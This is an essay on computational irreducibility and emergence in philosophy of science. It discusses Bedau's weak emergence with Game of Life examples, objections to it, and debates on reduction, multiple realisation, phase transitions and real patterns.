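A network that cannot simulate every step may still predict much of a system's later state. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the Game of Life as an example. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rule, while one with limited power would do better to learn which objects form and how they move. One such object, the glider, is a group of five cells that reappears every four steps, one place further along a diagonal. An observer who knows this can predict that a lone glider will move 100 places diagonally in 400 steps, without simulating the steps in between. The prediction fails if the glider hits something on the way.

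Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into what looks random to a limited observer and the structure that the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. They estimate epiplexity roughly by adding up, over all of training, how far a network's prediction error is above its final level. Running an automaton can increase both, although the rule and the starting row already determine every later row.

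A network can predict typical cases accurately and still fail on hard ones. Under rule 146, only about one block in two million is black after nine steps from a random starting row. A network that always predicted white would almost never be wrong on random rows, but it would be wrong about every block deliberately arranged to turn black. Similarly, a network could predict rule 110 well from random rows, as AlphaFold predicts natural proteins, without contradicting the hardness theorems.

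A network's failure to find a shortcut also doesn't show that none exists. In the rule 90 example, if the starting row is random, any three of the four relevant cells give no information about the answer. Training improves a network in small steps, but here accuracy doesn't improve until the network uses all four cells, so training could easily miss a shortcut that we can write in one line.

Unusual weather includes the most dangerous events. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite research in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned models did. Learned models do better when an event is new to one region but similar events have happened elsewhere, because they can apply what they learned from one place to another. Physics-based models do not need records of similar storms, because the equations of fluid motion hold for any state of the air, but their cloud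 formulas may still fail in conditions nobody has observed.

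## Computational irreducibility as an account of emergence

A tornado consists entirely of air and water, so it cannot change unless some of its molecules do. Yet meteorologists follow its path and strength without referring to its molecules. Philosophers call a phenomenon emergent if it depends on its parts but is also, in some way, independent of them. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, lists tornadoes, life and the mind as apparent examples, and warns that the two requirements can look inconsistent. Whether they are inconsistent depends on the kind of independence meant.

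### Extra powers or temporary ignorance

On one view, a whole can have powers that its parts do not give it. Elly Vintiadis, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, whose main examples were chemical reactions. Zinc and hydrogen chloride, for example, react to form zinc chloride, which has properties that neither has.

In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew the exact structure of ammonia. Broad thought that even the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like, because the smell cannot be deduced from the structure. This would be an example of strong emergence. Broad thought that chemistry might supply other examples, but within two years physicists had begun to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics.

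Bedau discusses a later version of strong emergence by Timothy O'Connor, in which an emergent property directly influences the parts of the object that has it. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic", and points out that its defenders kept citing the same old papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry as scientific evidence. Zwirn goes too far in writing that nobody defends strong emergence any more, since David Chalmers and some other philosophers have argued that consciousness is an example.

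In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a property is emergent only as long as current theories cannot explain it from the system's parts, so emergence disappears as science advances. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that many phenomena in biology and economics still have no explanation from more fundamental theories, even though physics has advanced greatly since 1948.

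The computational view lies between these two. The parts and their laws fix everything about the whole, so the whole has no extra powers. But working out the whole from the parts takes a long computation, and no future theory can shorten it.

### Bedau's weak emergence

Bedau calls a macrostate weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rule for the parts and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters the system later, and any chance events. To simulate the system, we apply the rule to every part at each step.

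His main example is the Game of Life. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life are easy to predict. In a row of three living cells, the middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The dead cells above and below the middle one have three living neighbours each and become alive. The row turns into a column, then back into a row, and keeps alternating. It is a row after every even number of steps, so it will be a row after a million steps.

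The R pentomino is harder. It has only five living cells, shown here as #:

```
step 0      step 1      step 2

                        . . # .
  . # #       # # #     . # # .
  # # .       # . .     # . . #
  . # .       # # .     . # # .
```

The number of living cells rises from five to six to seven. Bedau asks whether it will keep rising forever, as it does for "glider guns", patterns that regularly send out new gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the rule. After 1,103 steps, the pattern settles into still and blinking pieces that fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from a few gliders that move away. Bedau concludes that the limit on the pattern's growth is weakly emergent.

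He insists that this does not depend on our limitations. An intelligence like Laplace's could run the 1,103 steps much faster than we can, but it would still have to run them. Bedau calls this "crawling the causal web", meaning following each local cause to its local effects, in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008). His earlier paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, equates weak emergence with Wolfram's computational irreducibility.

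That paper also distinguishes weak emergence from a milder kind, which Bedau calls nominal. A circle has a shape but its points do not, so its shape is nominally emergent. The shape is not weakly emergent, because anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can derive it at once.

### A glider gun and a single cell

Strong emergence needs wholes that act on their own parts. Bedau argues that weakly emergent wholes can do this too, without any new forces. One of his glider guns sends out a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path is alive for 4 steps as each glider passes and dead for the next 42. The gun, a pattern of hundreds of cells, causes this rhythm in that cell.

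The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a general problem for such claims. If the earlier states of the neighbouring cells are enough to cause each change in this cell, the gun seems to have nothing left to cause. Bedau answers that the gun consists of cells, so what it causes is just what those cells cause, added up over space and time, and the gun and its cells are not separate causes of the same effect.

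On this account, independence concerns derivation, but Bedau adds a stronger form. If a messy arrangement of cells happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders, we can explain them only by following the cells that took part. If a gun sends out the same six gliders, we can also explain them by saying that a gun produced them, and many different arrangements of cells would have done the same. Bedau thinks that the independence in the first case lies only in what we can know, while in the second, which he calls robust, it reflects a real structure in the system.

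### Is it only in the mind?

In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) requires an emergent thing to be distinct from its parts and to have effects of its own. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, reports Wilson's objection that Bedau has described only a limit on knowledge, because a macrostate that we can derive only by simulation may still be nothing more than an arrangement of the parts.

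Berenstain replies that some limits on knowledge reflect facts about the world. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Alan Baker. We define an irrational number as one we cannot write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but this inability has nothing to do with our skill at arithmetic. Similarly, whether a short derivation exists does not depend on who is looking for it.

This reply shows that weak emergence would be objective. It does not give the macrostate effects beyond those of its parts, which Wilson asks for and Bedau does not claim. John Heil goes further than Wilson and has long argued that "higher level" describes ways of talking about the world, not layers of the world itself. On that view, "glider" is a useful word for certain arrangements of cells. Bedau can accept this about what exists and still claim that there is no shortcut for deriving from the rule what the arrangements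 will do.

Zwirn gives the mind a larger part in emergence, which he says combines an objective fact, that the process is computationally irreducible, with our surprise at the result. Rule 254 does not surprise us because we can run it in our heads and see that it will produce a solid block, but we cannot do this for rule 110. Beings who could imagine thousands of steps at once might not be surprised by Langton's ant, but they would be surprised by some longer process.

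In *Computational and Conceptual Emergence*, Humphreys (2008) distinguishes emergence in what we can infer, in the concepts we need, and in what exists. He classes weak emergence as a computational form of the inferential kind. Difficulty of inference and the need for new concepts don't always occur together. The rule of the Game of Life mentions only living and dead cells, so someone could run it perfectly without ever thinking of a glider. Yet once we have the concept, we can easily predict where a lone glider will be. Conversely, describing the centre cell of row 1,000,000 of rule 30 requires no new concept, but nobody knows a quick way to find its colour.

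### Where simulation ends

Bedau's definition depends on a clear difference between simulating a system and deriving its state in some other way. Baker, whom Berenstain also cites on this point, takes simulation to mean repeating the rule step by step. On that reading, simulation can take us to step 1,103 of the R pentomino, but it cannot show that the pattern has stopped growing for good. To show that, we have to argue that the still pieces stay still, that the blinking ones repeat, and that the escaping gliders will not hit anything. Simulating more steps could not replace this argument, because the claim covers infinitely many steps.

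Bedau could say that a macrostate is weakly emergent if we cannot derive it without some simulation, even if we also need an argument. But then we need to know that no argument could replace the simulation, and a short argument can be easy to miss. He gives a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell is alive at the next step exactly when two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost every starting pattern in this variant spreads in an irregular mass. Bedau says that we know this only from watching many runs, and that nobody can derive unlimited growth from the rule without simulation.

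For some starting patterns, we can at least derive unlimited spread. Suppose that the highest row with any living cells contains just two, side by side:

```
next row up     0 1 1 0
highest row     0 1 1 0
count above     1 2 2 1
```

The cells in the row above have living neighbours only in this highest row. The two directly above the pair have two living neighbours each and become alive. The cells on either side of those have one and stay dead. The new highest row is therefore the same pair, one place higher, and this repeats forever, whatever the rest of the pattern does. This proves, without running any steps, that the pattern never stops spreading, but it does not establish how many cells are alive, which is Bedau's test of growth.

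Bedau admits he has no proof that simulation is the only way to derive the R pentomino's fate, or the behavior in most of his other examples. He thinks these claims still have strong empirical support, because simulation is the only method that works in practice. As the history of multiplication showed, the lack of a known alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

A single starting pattern also raises a problem that we met when defining irreducibility, because a program can store the answer for the R pentomino and print it. Bedau would say that printing an answer is not deriving it, so his claim has to be that every proof of the answer from the rule is about as long as the simulation. Nobody has shown this. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down, because the Game of Life can imitate any computer, but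 this theorem does not imply anything about the R pentomino in particular.

### Noise and patterns

Many irregular arrangements of cells also seem derivable only by simulation, so they are weakly emergent under Bedau's definition. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, the philosopher Philippe Huneman therefore requires that a process be irreducible at the level of its parts and also have stable regularities at a higher level. Coarse-graining could produce those regularities by removing the irreducibility.

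Berenstain also requires the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. A full list takes 144 bits, and she says that naming only the black cells would take 29. That figure is too low. Identifying which 28 cells are black takes about 99 bits if they can be anywhere, plus a few more to give the number 28. The total is still under 144, so the grid is compressible.

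But the same calculation works for 28 black cells scattered at random. The condition excludes only noise in which the two colours are almost equally common.

Berenstain's condition does not exclude even all of that. She measures compressibility by the shortest program that produces the state. As we saw, a short program can print any row of rule 30, however random the row looks. Every later state of an automaton that starts from a simple pattern is compressible in this sense. Of the two cases she takes from Humphreys, her condition therefore lets in the one in which an automaton turns an ordered starting state into a random-looking one, and excludes the one in which the states are random from start to finish.

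Berenstain could require a short description that is also quick to use. This would exclude rule 30's rows if no shortcut exists, and keep gliders, whose description makes them easy to predict. But "quick" needs a time limit, and she wants a measure that does not depend on anyone's interests.

### Predicting by running ahead

Since Bedau's macrostates follow from the rule, we can predict them by simulating the system. He accepts this, but suggests that some people would not call it prediction, because all we do is watch the behaviour unfold.

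In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, a preprint about the social sciences, Lohse (2025) considers this too restrictive. His example is Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. Two types of people live on a grid, and each person moves if more than, say, 70% of their neighbours are of the other type. Although everyone tolerates a mixed area, the grid separates into neighbourhoods of one type each. Lohse grants that we cannot deduce the final pattern without simulation. But if a real town met the model's assumptions, a computer could forecast the separation before it happened. Social scientists who want to explain society through individuals therefore need not worry about this kind of emergence.

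Lohse is right that simulations can be predictions, as physics-based weather forecasts show. Whether a simulation finishes in time depends on how fast the computer is compared with the system. People move house slowly, so a computer can easily simulate a town faster than the town changes. The simulated bacterium ran far more slowly than the real one, so it could not have forecast that cell's division. Even a simulation that runs faster than the system does not shorten the computation, because the computer still goes through every step.

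Lohse then looks for stronger barriers to predicting societies. The philosopher Achim Stephan suggests that societies are chaotic, so that tiny events can redirect them. His example is an improvised answer at a press conference in November 1989, which led to the opening of the Berlin Wall and changed the politics of both German states. Lohse replies that a suggestive example does not establish chaos in the technical sense, which would require a mathematical model of the society and data to test it. Even if Stephan is right, the obstacle to prediction would be a lack of exact data rather than the lack of a computational shortcut.

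### Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma

Tabatabaei Ghomi asks what irreducibility would prevent us from predicting. He considers several interpretations of the term and argues that each rules out only prediction that covers all cases at once, extends over unlimited time or is perfectly precise.

If irreducibility means that a system is subject to the halting problem, no single method predicts every case. But separate methods could each predict many cases, and scientists do not need a single method that covers them all.

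If it means that no program's running time grows more slowly, the guarantee holds only in the long run. His example is a colony that starts with one bacterium and doubles in every generation. Program A adds one for each bacterium present, so it takes 2^n - 1 additions to reach generation n. Program B doubles the total once per generation. Program C calculates 2^n by repeated squaring. He also considers a wasteful version of B, which takes more steps per generation. If it takes 100, the counts are:

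| Generations | A | B | Wasteful B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 500 | 3 |
| 9 | 511 | 9 | 900 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 |

Program A's work grows exponentially, but for the first nine generations A finishes before the wasteful version of program B. B always finishes before its wasteful version, although the work of both grows at the same rate. We therefore cannot tell from growth rates which program will finish first over a limited number of generations.

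If irreducibility means that exact prediction is NP-hard, approximate answers may still be easy to find. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. He reports that for 100 towns, a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries, but that is the time needed to try every route. Programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of towns by excluding most routes early, which supports his point that a hard class of problems can contain many manageable ones.

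He then argues that prediction comes in degrees, using the Brier score for weather forecasts. For each day, we take the probability that the forecaster gave to each outcome and subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not. We square the differences, add them up, and average over the days. Perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst possible score is 2. He imagines ten rainy days:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Score |
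|---|---|---|
| Archangel | Certain of rain every day | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% confident, right on six days | 0.48 |
| Bold | 90% confident, right on six days | 0.66 |
| Demon | Certain of sunshine every day | 2 |

Cautious and Bold make the same predictions, but Bold loses points for overconfidence. Real forecasts fall between Archangel's and Demon's, and we still call the good ones successful.

This leads to a dilemma for Bedau. If "unpredictable" means that we cannot predict a system perfectly, then every physical system is unpredictable, and emergence is trivial. If it means that we cannot predict a system well enough, then irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability, and what counts as emergent depends on our standards. Huneman's claim about the level of the parts has the same problem.

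### Does the dilemma hold?

The first half of the dilemma combines two reasons why predictions fail. We cannot predict a real pendulum perfectly because we cannot measure it perfectly. But Bedau's definition assumes that we have the complete microscopic facts. With those facts, an ideal pendulum's position follows from a formula, so it is not weakly emergent. Cellular automata show the difference because we know their rules and starting rows exactly. We can predict any cell of rule 90 perfectly with a few digit comparisons, but nobody knows how to do this for rule 30. So even if the standard is perfect prediction, the account does not count everything as emergent.

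Many properties may still qualify as weakly emergent. Bedau accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules, and says that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception". He leaves it to scientists to find the interesting cases.

The second half relies partly on coarse-graining. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, however we define it, disappears when we coarse-grain a system, and his example is Israeli and Goldenfeld's reduction of rule 110 to rule 0. But we saw that this reduction is trivial, that their more informative versions of rule 110 are as complex as the original, and that they found no coarse-graining of rule 30. Coarse-graining can make a system predictable, as it does for rule 146, but it isn't guaranteed to.

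Brier scores should also be compared with a baseline. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% every day scores 0.5, so Cautious is barely better than that, and Bold is worse. Similarly, it is always possible to forecast the colour of rule 30's centre cell in a distant row, but no known quick method does noticeably better than a 50% forecast.

Even approximate prediction can be impossible. In the chains of particles that Shiraishi and Matsumoto designed, a program that halts sets off a change in most of the chain. Even a rough forecast of the chain's long-run average would therefore reveal whether the program halts, so no algorithm can reliably make such a forecast for every chain. Their result requires unlimited time and an infinite chain. The lower bound on the time needed to predict rule 110 requires neither, but it may be small, and we do not know for which numbers of steps it applies.

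His point about "all cases" is harder to answer. Both results depend on starting states that encode a program, and neither rules out a method that works for nearly all the states that occur in practice.

### Naming the quantity and the precision

A defender of weak emergence can respond by specifying the quantity to predict, the accuracy required, the range of starting states and times, and how much computation a method must save to count as a shortcut. In Rule 30, for example, about half the cells are black in the rows computed so far, so we can guess that row 1,000,000 has roughly a million black cells. That approximate number is easy to predict, but the colour of the row's centre cell may be weakly emergent.

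We choose how accurate a prediction must be, but whether a shortcut can achieve that accuracy doesn't depend on us. Similarly, we decide what distance counts as a long walk, but not how far away the station is. So the account can be relative to a standard without being subjective.

Tabatabaei Ghomi draws another objection from Paul Hovda's attempt to measure degrees of emergence by the amount of simulation needed. Hovda found that this amount depends partly on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as one step. The same difficulty arose earlier with rule 30, whose running time depends on the kind of Turing machine.

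One way around this problem is to count only enormous savings. We could call a process reducible only if some program can predict it in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits in the row number. The same processes pass this test under ordinary models of computation, because these models can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. Rule 90 passes if we predict only a single cell. But the test ignores savings that matter in practice. Rule 30 might still count as irreducible even if a method found a cell of row 1,000,000 in a thousand steps instead of 10^12.

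The specific version also loses some of the account's appeal. We can call a phenomenon emergent only for a given quantity at a given accuracy. Proofs become harder because they have to exclude every faster program that gives a good enough answer, and nobody can yet exclude even the faster programs that give exact answers for rule 30. For real systems, we usually don't know the exact rule that such a proof would start from.

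On this account, whether a bacterium's behaviour is emergent depends on the behaviour and the accuracy required. Scott and Hwa's growth laws use a couple of measured numbers to predict how much a useless protein will slow its growth, so that effect is not emergent at the accuracy of their experiments. Loop coverage usually, but not always, predicts whether its two chromosomes will separate. Predicting when a particular protein molecule will form may require every step of the simulation and a record of every chance collision.

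## Whether a complete microscopic derivation would explain

Suppose someone could instantly simulate any number of particles. She could then derive from the particles alone when a protein molecule forms in a cell or where a storm goes. Whether her derivation would explain the result as well as a higher-level account does is a separate question.

### A square peg and a round hole

In *Philosophy and our mental life*, Hilary Putnam argued that a complete microscopic derivation often would not explain the outcome. He imagined a board with two holes, one square and 1 inch wide, the other round and 1 inch across. A rigid cube with sides of 15/16 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. Each face is narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the round one.

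We could also list every atom in the peg and the board, and calculate what happens each time someone pushes the peg at a hole. Putnam accepted that this would let us deduce the result, but denied that it would explain it, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and the list obscures them. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, answers that reduction may require only the deduction. On that definition, the peg's behaviour reduces to that of its atoms even if the derivation explains it badly.

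Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thinks the atomic account explains why the peg fits the square hole, in more detail than Putnam wants. He contrasts it with the claim that the peg fits because it is green. That claim is wrong because the colour has no effect on the fit, whereas the atoms cause it entirely. Sober sees the choice between a short general explanation and a long detailed one as a matter of taste, and writes that "science has room for both lumpers and splitters".

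### One kind, many realisations

Putnam's argument concerns single events. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, makes a similar argument about laws. His example is Gresham's law in economics, often summed up as "bad money drives out good". Every payment is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But some payments use strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor sees almost no chance that any law of physics would mention that list. Philosophers call a kind such as payment multiply realisable, because many different physical arrangements can produce it.

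Fodor thinks that joining laws with "or" does not make a new law. Sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and friction produces heat, but he does not think it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. He concludes that the higher-level sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together". If very different arrangements of neurons could do the same psychological job, we would still need psychology even if neurons were large enough to watch.

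Sober doubts that containing a list stops a statement from being a law. For example, the law that water boils at any temperature above 100 °C could also be written with a list of temperatures. If we know every physical realisation of a higher-level kind, and what each one leads to, we can derive the higher-level law, and Sober sees no reason to deny that this derivation explains it.

Jaegwon Kim agreed with Fodor that mental states have many realisations but drew the opposite conclusion. Kim (1992), *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses the example of jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then discover that every one was jadeite. They would give us no reason to expect nephrite to be green. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws, a well-supported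 one about jadeite and an untested one about nephrite.

If we ignored this, we could easily support almost any claim. Observing many green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green". If it equally supported "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", it would also support "all ravens are green", because the longer claim implies it.

Kim thinks that pain may be like jade. If experiments showed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in people, this would be because of how human brains are wired, so we could infer little about Martians with different wiring. There would then be separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on, but no general science of pain. McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from a question that Fodor asked while defending his view against Kim.

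Whether Kim is right about a particular kind depends on whether anything makes its realisations behave alike. We can learn about nitrogen from experiments on helium, because the pressure of any thin gas depends only on its volume, the number of molecules and their average kinetic energy. Similarly, the renormalization group explains why exponents measured in a magnet also apply to a fluid. Kim could answer that such realisations share a physical feature, so these laws reduce. Fodor could accept much of this, since he expects lower-level theories to explain why different realisations behave alike. But he denies that every higher-level kind must match a single kind in physics.

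### What would have made a difference

We need a test for whether the peg's atomic details are relevant. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward argued that an explanation should show how the outcome would have changed if we had changed the factors it mentions. In 2008 Michael Strevens proposed finding those factors by starting with a complete causal account that guarantees the outcome, then removing details or making them vaguer as long as the account still guarantees it.

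Doing this to the list of atoms removes their positions and leaves the peg's size and rigidity. Even 15/16 inch is more exact than necessary, since any rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 inch and 1 inch would fit only the square hole. Strevens also requires that the remaining cases produce the outcome in a similar way. Otherwise we could always make an explanation vaguer by adding "or" and some unrelated cause, which is close to Kim's problem with jade.

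The test gives clear answers for a gas. Take 10^23 molecules in a cylinder of four litres at a pressure of one atmosphere, with a valve that opens at 1.5 atmospheres. Someone slowly pushes a piston in until the volume is two litres, while the temperature stays the same. The pressure rises to two atmospheres and the valve opens. We can ask what would have happened if we had changed one thing:

| Change | Final pressure | Valve |
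|---|---|---|
| Stop the piston at three litres | 1.33 atmospheres | Stays shut |
| Start with half as many molecules | 1 atmosphere | Stays shut |
| Halve the absolute temperature | 1 atmosphere | Stays shut |
| Swap the positions and velocities of two molecules of the same kind | 2 atmospheres | Opens |
| Rearrange all the molecules at random, at the same volume and temperature | 2 atmospheres, almost certainly | Opens |

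Volume, temperature and the number of molecules pass the test. The gas's particular microstate fails it, because almost any other microstate with the same macrostate would also have opened the valve. The valve would stay shut if, for example, every molecule happened to be in the half of the cylinder away from it, but the probability of that is about 1 in 2^(10^23).

Sober raises a difficulty for tests of this kind. To compare the two levels fairly, it seems we should also change the volume while leaving every molecule as it was, which is impossible. But the test does not need this comparison. Every change in the table is a change to the microstate, and apart from the rare exceptions, only those that also alter the volume, the temperature or the number of molecules keep the valve shut. We can therefore find out which features of the microstate matter without separating the gas from its molecules.

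The test does not always favour the higher level. Sober gives the example of smoking. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two harmful ingredients, equally often, and that one gives lung cancer to 20% of smokers and the other to 10%. If we know only that someone smoked, we would put her risk at 15%, but if we also know the ingredient, we would put it at 20% or 10%. The ingredients might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. The microscopic detail makes a difference here, so a good explanation should include it.

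For the solar system, the relevant level of description depends on the question. Mercury's exact starting position helps explain why it is ejected in one simulated future and not in another, but not why ejections are rare. Microscopic details are by definition irrelevant to questions about the future of a closed set of variables.

Sober is right that how much detail we want is partly a matter of taste. But once we have chosen a question, our taste does not affect which details make a difference to the answer.

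### Explanations that need an infinite system

The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that some explanations must leave out detail and also idealise the system as having infinitely many particles, which no real system has. His main example is phase transitions, such as boiling.

Physicists define a phase transition as a point where a quantity such as the free energy, from which they can calculate a material's other thermal properties, stops varying smoothly with temperature. To calculate the free energy of a model with finitely many microstates, we add up a term e^(-E/kT) for each one, where E is its energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, then take the logarithm and multiply by -kT. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with T, so the free energy also varies smoothly. By the strict definition, then, boiling in a finite pot of water is not a phase transition. Batterman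 concludes that the limit of infinite size is an essential part of explaining phase transitions, which a derivation for the real, finite pot could not replace.

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield replies that the behaviour we want to explain already appears, very nearly, in finite systems. A toy model shows how nearly. Suppose that N water molecules at atmospheric pressure are either all liquid or all vapour. Turning water into steam takes about 13.1 kT of heat per molecule at the boiling point, 373 kelvin. At a temperature d degrees above that point, the odds of vapour against liquid are therefore about

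e^(13.1 N d / 373)

For these odds to rise from 1 in 99 to 99 to 1, the temperature has to rise by about 260/N degrees:

| Molecules | Temperature range of the change |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 degrees |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00026 degrees |
| 10^23 (three grams of water) | about 3 × 10^-21 degrees |

The change is smooth in every row, but in the last row it is too sharp to distinguish from a sudden jump with any thermometer. The infinite model gives an exact jump and is easier to work with, and the finite models show why it works so well.

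Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, uses such cases to reject the idea that emergence and reduction exclude each other. By emergence he means behaviour that is novel and robust, and by reduction a kind of derivation. Boiling is novel and robust compared with what a few molecules do, and we can derive it. In a companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he again argues that the two can occur together, and also that emergence is independent of whether the parts fix the whole. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) takes his message to be that emergence and reduction have no necessary connection, and adds that he does not think emergence always involves a limit.

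Batterman's supporters can reply that the finite calculation shows only that one pot of water boils, while the renormalization group explains why so many different materials behave alike near their critical points. Strictly, its fixed point belongs to an infinite system. But a cube of 10^23 atoms is about 46 million atoms wide, so we can halve its width in atoms about 25 times. In the three-dimensional Ising model, each halving shrinks even the slowest-fading irrelevant detail to about 0.56 of its previous size, so less than a millionth is left after 25 halvings. The effects of microscopic differences therefore almost disappear in finite samples too.

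### Arrows that point down

Steven Weinberg gave the best-known defence of reductionism by a physicist. Condensed Concepts (2024), a physics blog, recounts a 1987 talk in which he discussed his testimony to the US Congress in favour of building a giant particle accelerator. Anderson testified against the accelerator. Weinberg held that particle physics is more fundamental than other areas because "the arrows of explanation point down".

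He set out the idea more fully in a 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books. He pictures every scientific principle as a dot on a chart, with arrows flowing into it from the principles that explain it. If we follow the arrows backwards, they all seem to lead to one source, the simplest laws of physics. He distinguishes this "grand" reductionism from the "petty" kind, which explains things by their constituents. For example, Einstein explained Newton's law of gravity with a new principle about spacetime, without saying what anything is made of.

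Weinberg claims that cold fronts have no laws of their own that are logically independent of physics. They behave as they do because of the properties of air and water, which come from chemistry and physics. He does not claim that anyone could forecast the weather by following particles. He accepts that a forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts, and that we find life and minds more interesting than a printout of particle motions.

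The evidence supports him on this. Physicists have explained the gas law, chemical bonds and the critical exponents that fluids and magnets share from microphysics. Fodor agrees that lower-level science explains why higher-level laws have exceptions, such as a lapse in behaviour that has a physiological cause.

Weinberg sets aside initial conditions and historical accidents, which physics does not explain. Putnam thought these were a problem for reduction, because the laws of a capitalist economy depend on conditions that are accidental as far as physics is concerned. Lugg replies that the same is true within physics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow approximately from Newton's laws only if the Sun is much heavier than the planets and the planets are far apart, yet we still say that Kepler's laws reduce to Newton's.

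Weinberg's arrows of explanation connect principles, so they explain why pegs are rigid and why gases obey the gas law, but they do not settle Putnam's question. Someone who asks why a particular valve opened wants to know what the opening depended on. The answer is the gas's volume, temperature and number of molecules, even though physics explains why those quantities matter.

### Are levels only in our models?

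The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) goes further than Weinberg, arguing in *Reductionism* that the world has only one level, that of elementary particles and forces, and that higher levels belong only to our models of it. Engineers model a Boeing 747 without representing quarks because a quark-level model would take far too long to run and would not fit on all the computers in the world. If they could run it, he says, it would predict better than their usual models and would contain all the facts about the wings, although nothing in it would be labelled "wing".

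Yudkowsky tells of a man who said he had been a naval gunner and believed that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells. Yudkowsky replied that relativity is always more accurate, just slower to calculate. For a shell that travels 20 kilometres at 800 metres a second, the two theories' predictions differ by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A gunner who uses Newton's laws has chosen a simpler model, but the shell still obeys the same physics as everything else.

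Yudkowsky is right that an aeroplane needs no extra forces at the level of its wings, but it does not follow that levels are only a convenience. Using the Game of Life, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every element, whether or not anyone ever finds such a description.

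Running the rule for 400 steps on a grid of 200 by 200 cells takes 16 million cell updates. Someone who knows how gliders move can predict where a lone glider will be without doing any of these updates, unless it hits something. She accepts a small risk of error in return for doing far less computation. Dennett compares such predictions to bets that will make her rich if the odds she accepts allow for occasional failures.

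Now suppose she treats the R pentomino as an object that moves steadily in the same way. It also has five living cells and obeys the same rule, but it spreads, breaks up and throws out gliders, so she would lose her bets. Her computer, her interests and her fondness for simple models are the same as before, and only the arrangement of the cells differs. So although "glider" is a word in our model, whether a model that uses it makes good predictions is a fact about the grid.

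Dennett extends this to a machine. The Game of Life can contain a computer, and a self-reproducing one would take up about 10^13 cells. If it played chess against itself, we could predict much of what the cells would do by asking which move is best. Someone who knew nothing about chess could still calculate the state of every cell, but might never notice that the machine was playing.

Dennett's definition of a real pattern is too broad on its own. It would count every long row of rule 30, because a short program prints it. The answer to Yudkowsky depends on patterns reducing the computation needed for prediction, which gliders do but rule 30's rows, as far as anyone knows, do not. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how strongly Dennett's account commits him to the reality of patterns, and proposes a stricter test under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can faithfully interpret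 the system as having it.

Two people can also use different real patterns in the same data. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is rarely wrong but takes more work. Both can make money by betting on their predictions. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since none of it adds a new force or object to the grid. But he would then have to accept that which higher-level descriptions work depends on the world as well as on the limits of our computers.

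### Cost and relevance

Tracking gliders saves us work, but that reason for using higher-level variables would disappear if computing power were unlimited. Laplace's intelligence could predict a storm without the idea of a cold front. Higher-level variables would still be relevant to explaining why things happen. To learn why the valve opened, the intelligence would have to compare the microstates that open it with those that do not. It would find that, with extremely rare exceptions, volume, temperature and the number of molecules account for the difference. More computing power would make the comparison easier but would not change the result.

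Either reason can apply without the other. In the Ehrenfest model of two connected chambers, tracking only the number of molecules on the left saves almost no computation. The higher-level explanation is still the right explanation of how that number changes, because it makes no difference which molecules are on the left.

In Rule 30, by contrast, the only known way to find the colour of the centre cell in a distant row takes a great deal of computation, and nobody has found a higher-level variable that the colour depends on. The best available explanation of the colour in row 1,000,000, for example, is the computation itself. A process can therefore be computationally irreducible without having any known higher-level explanation.
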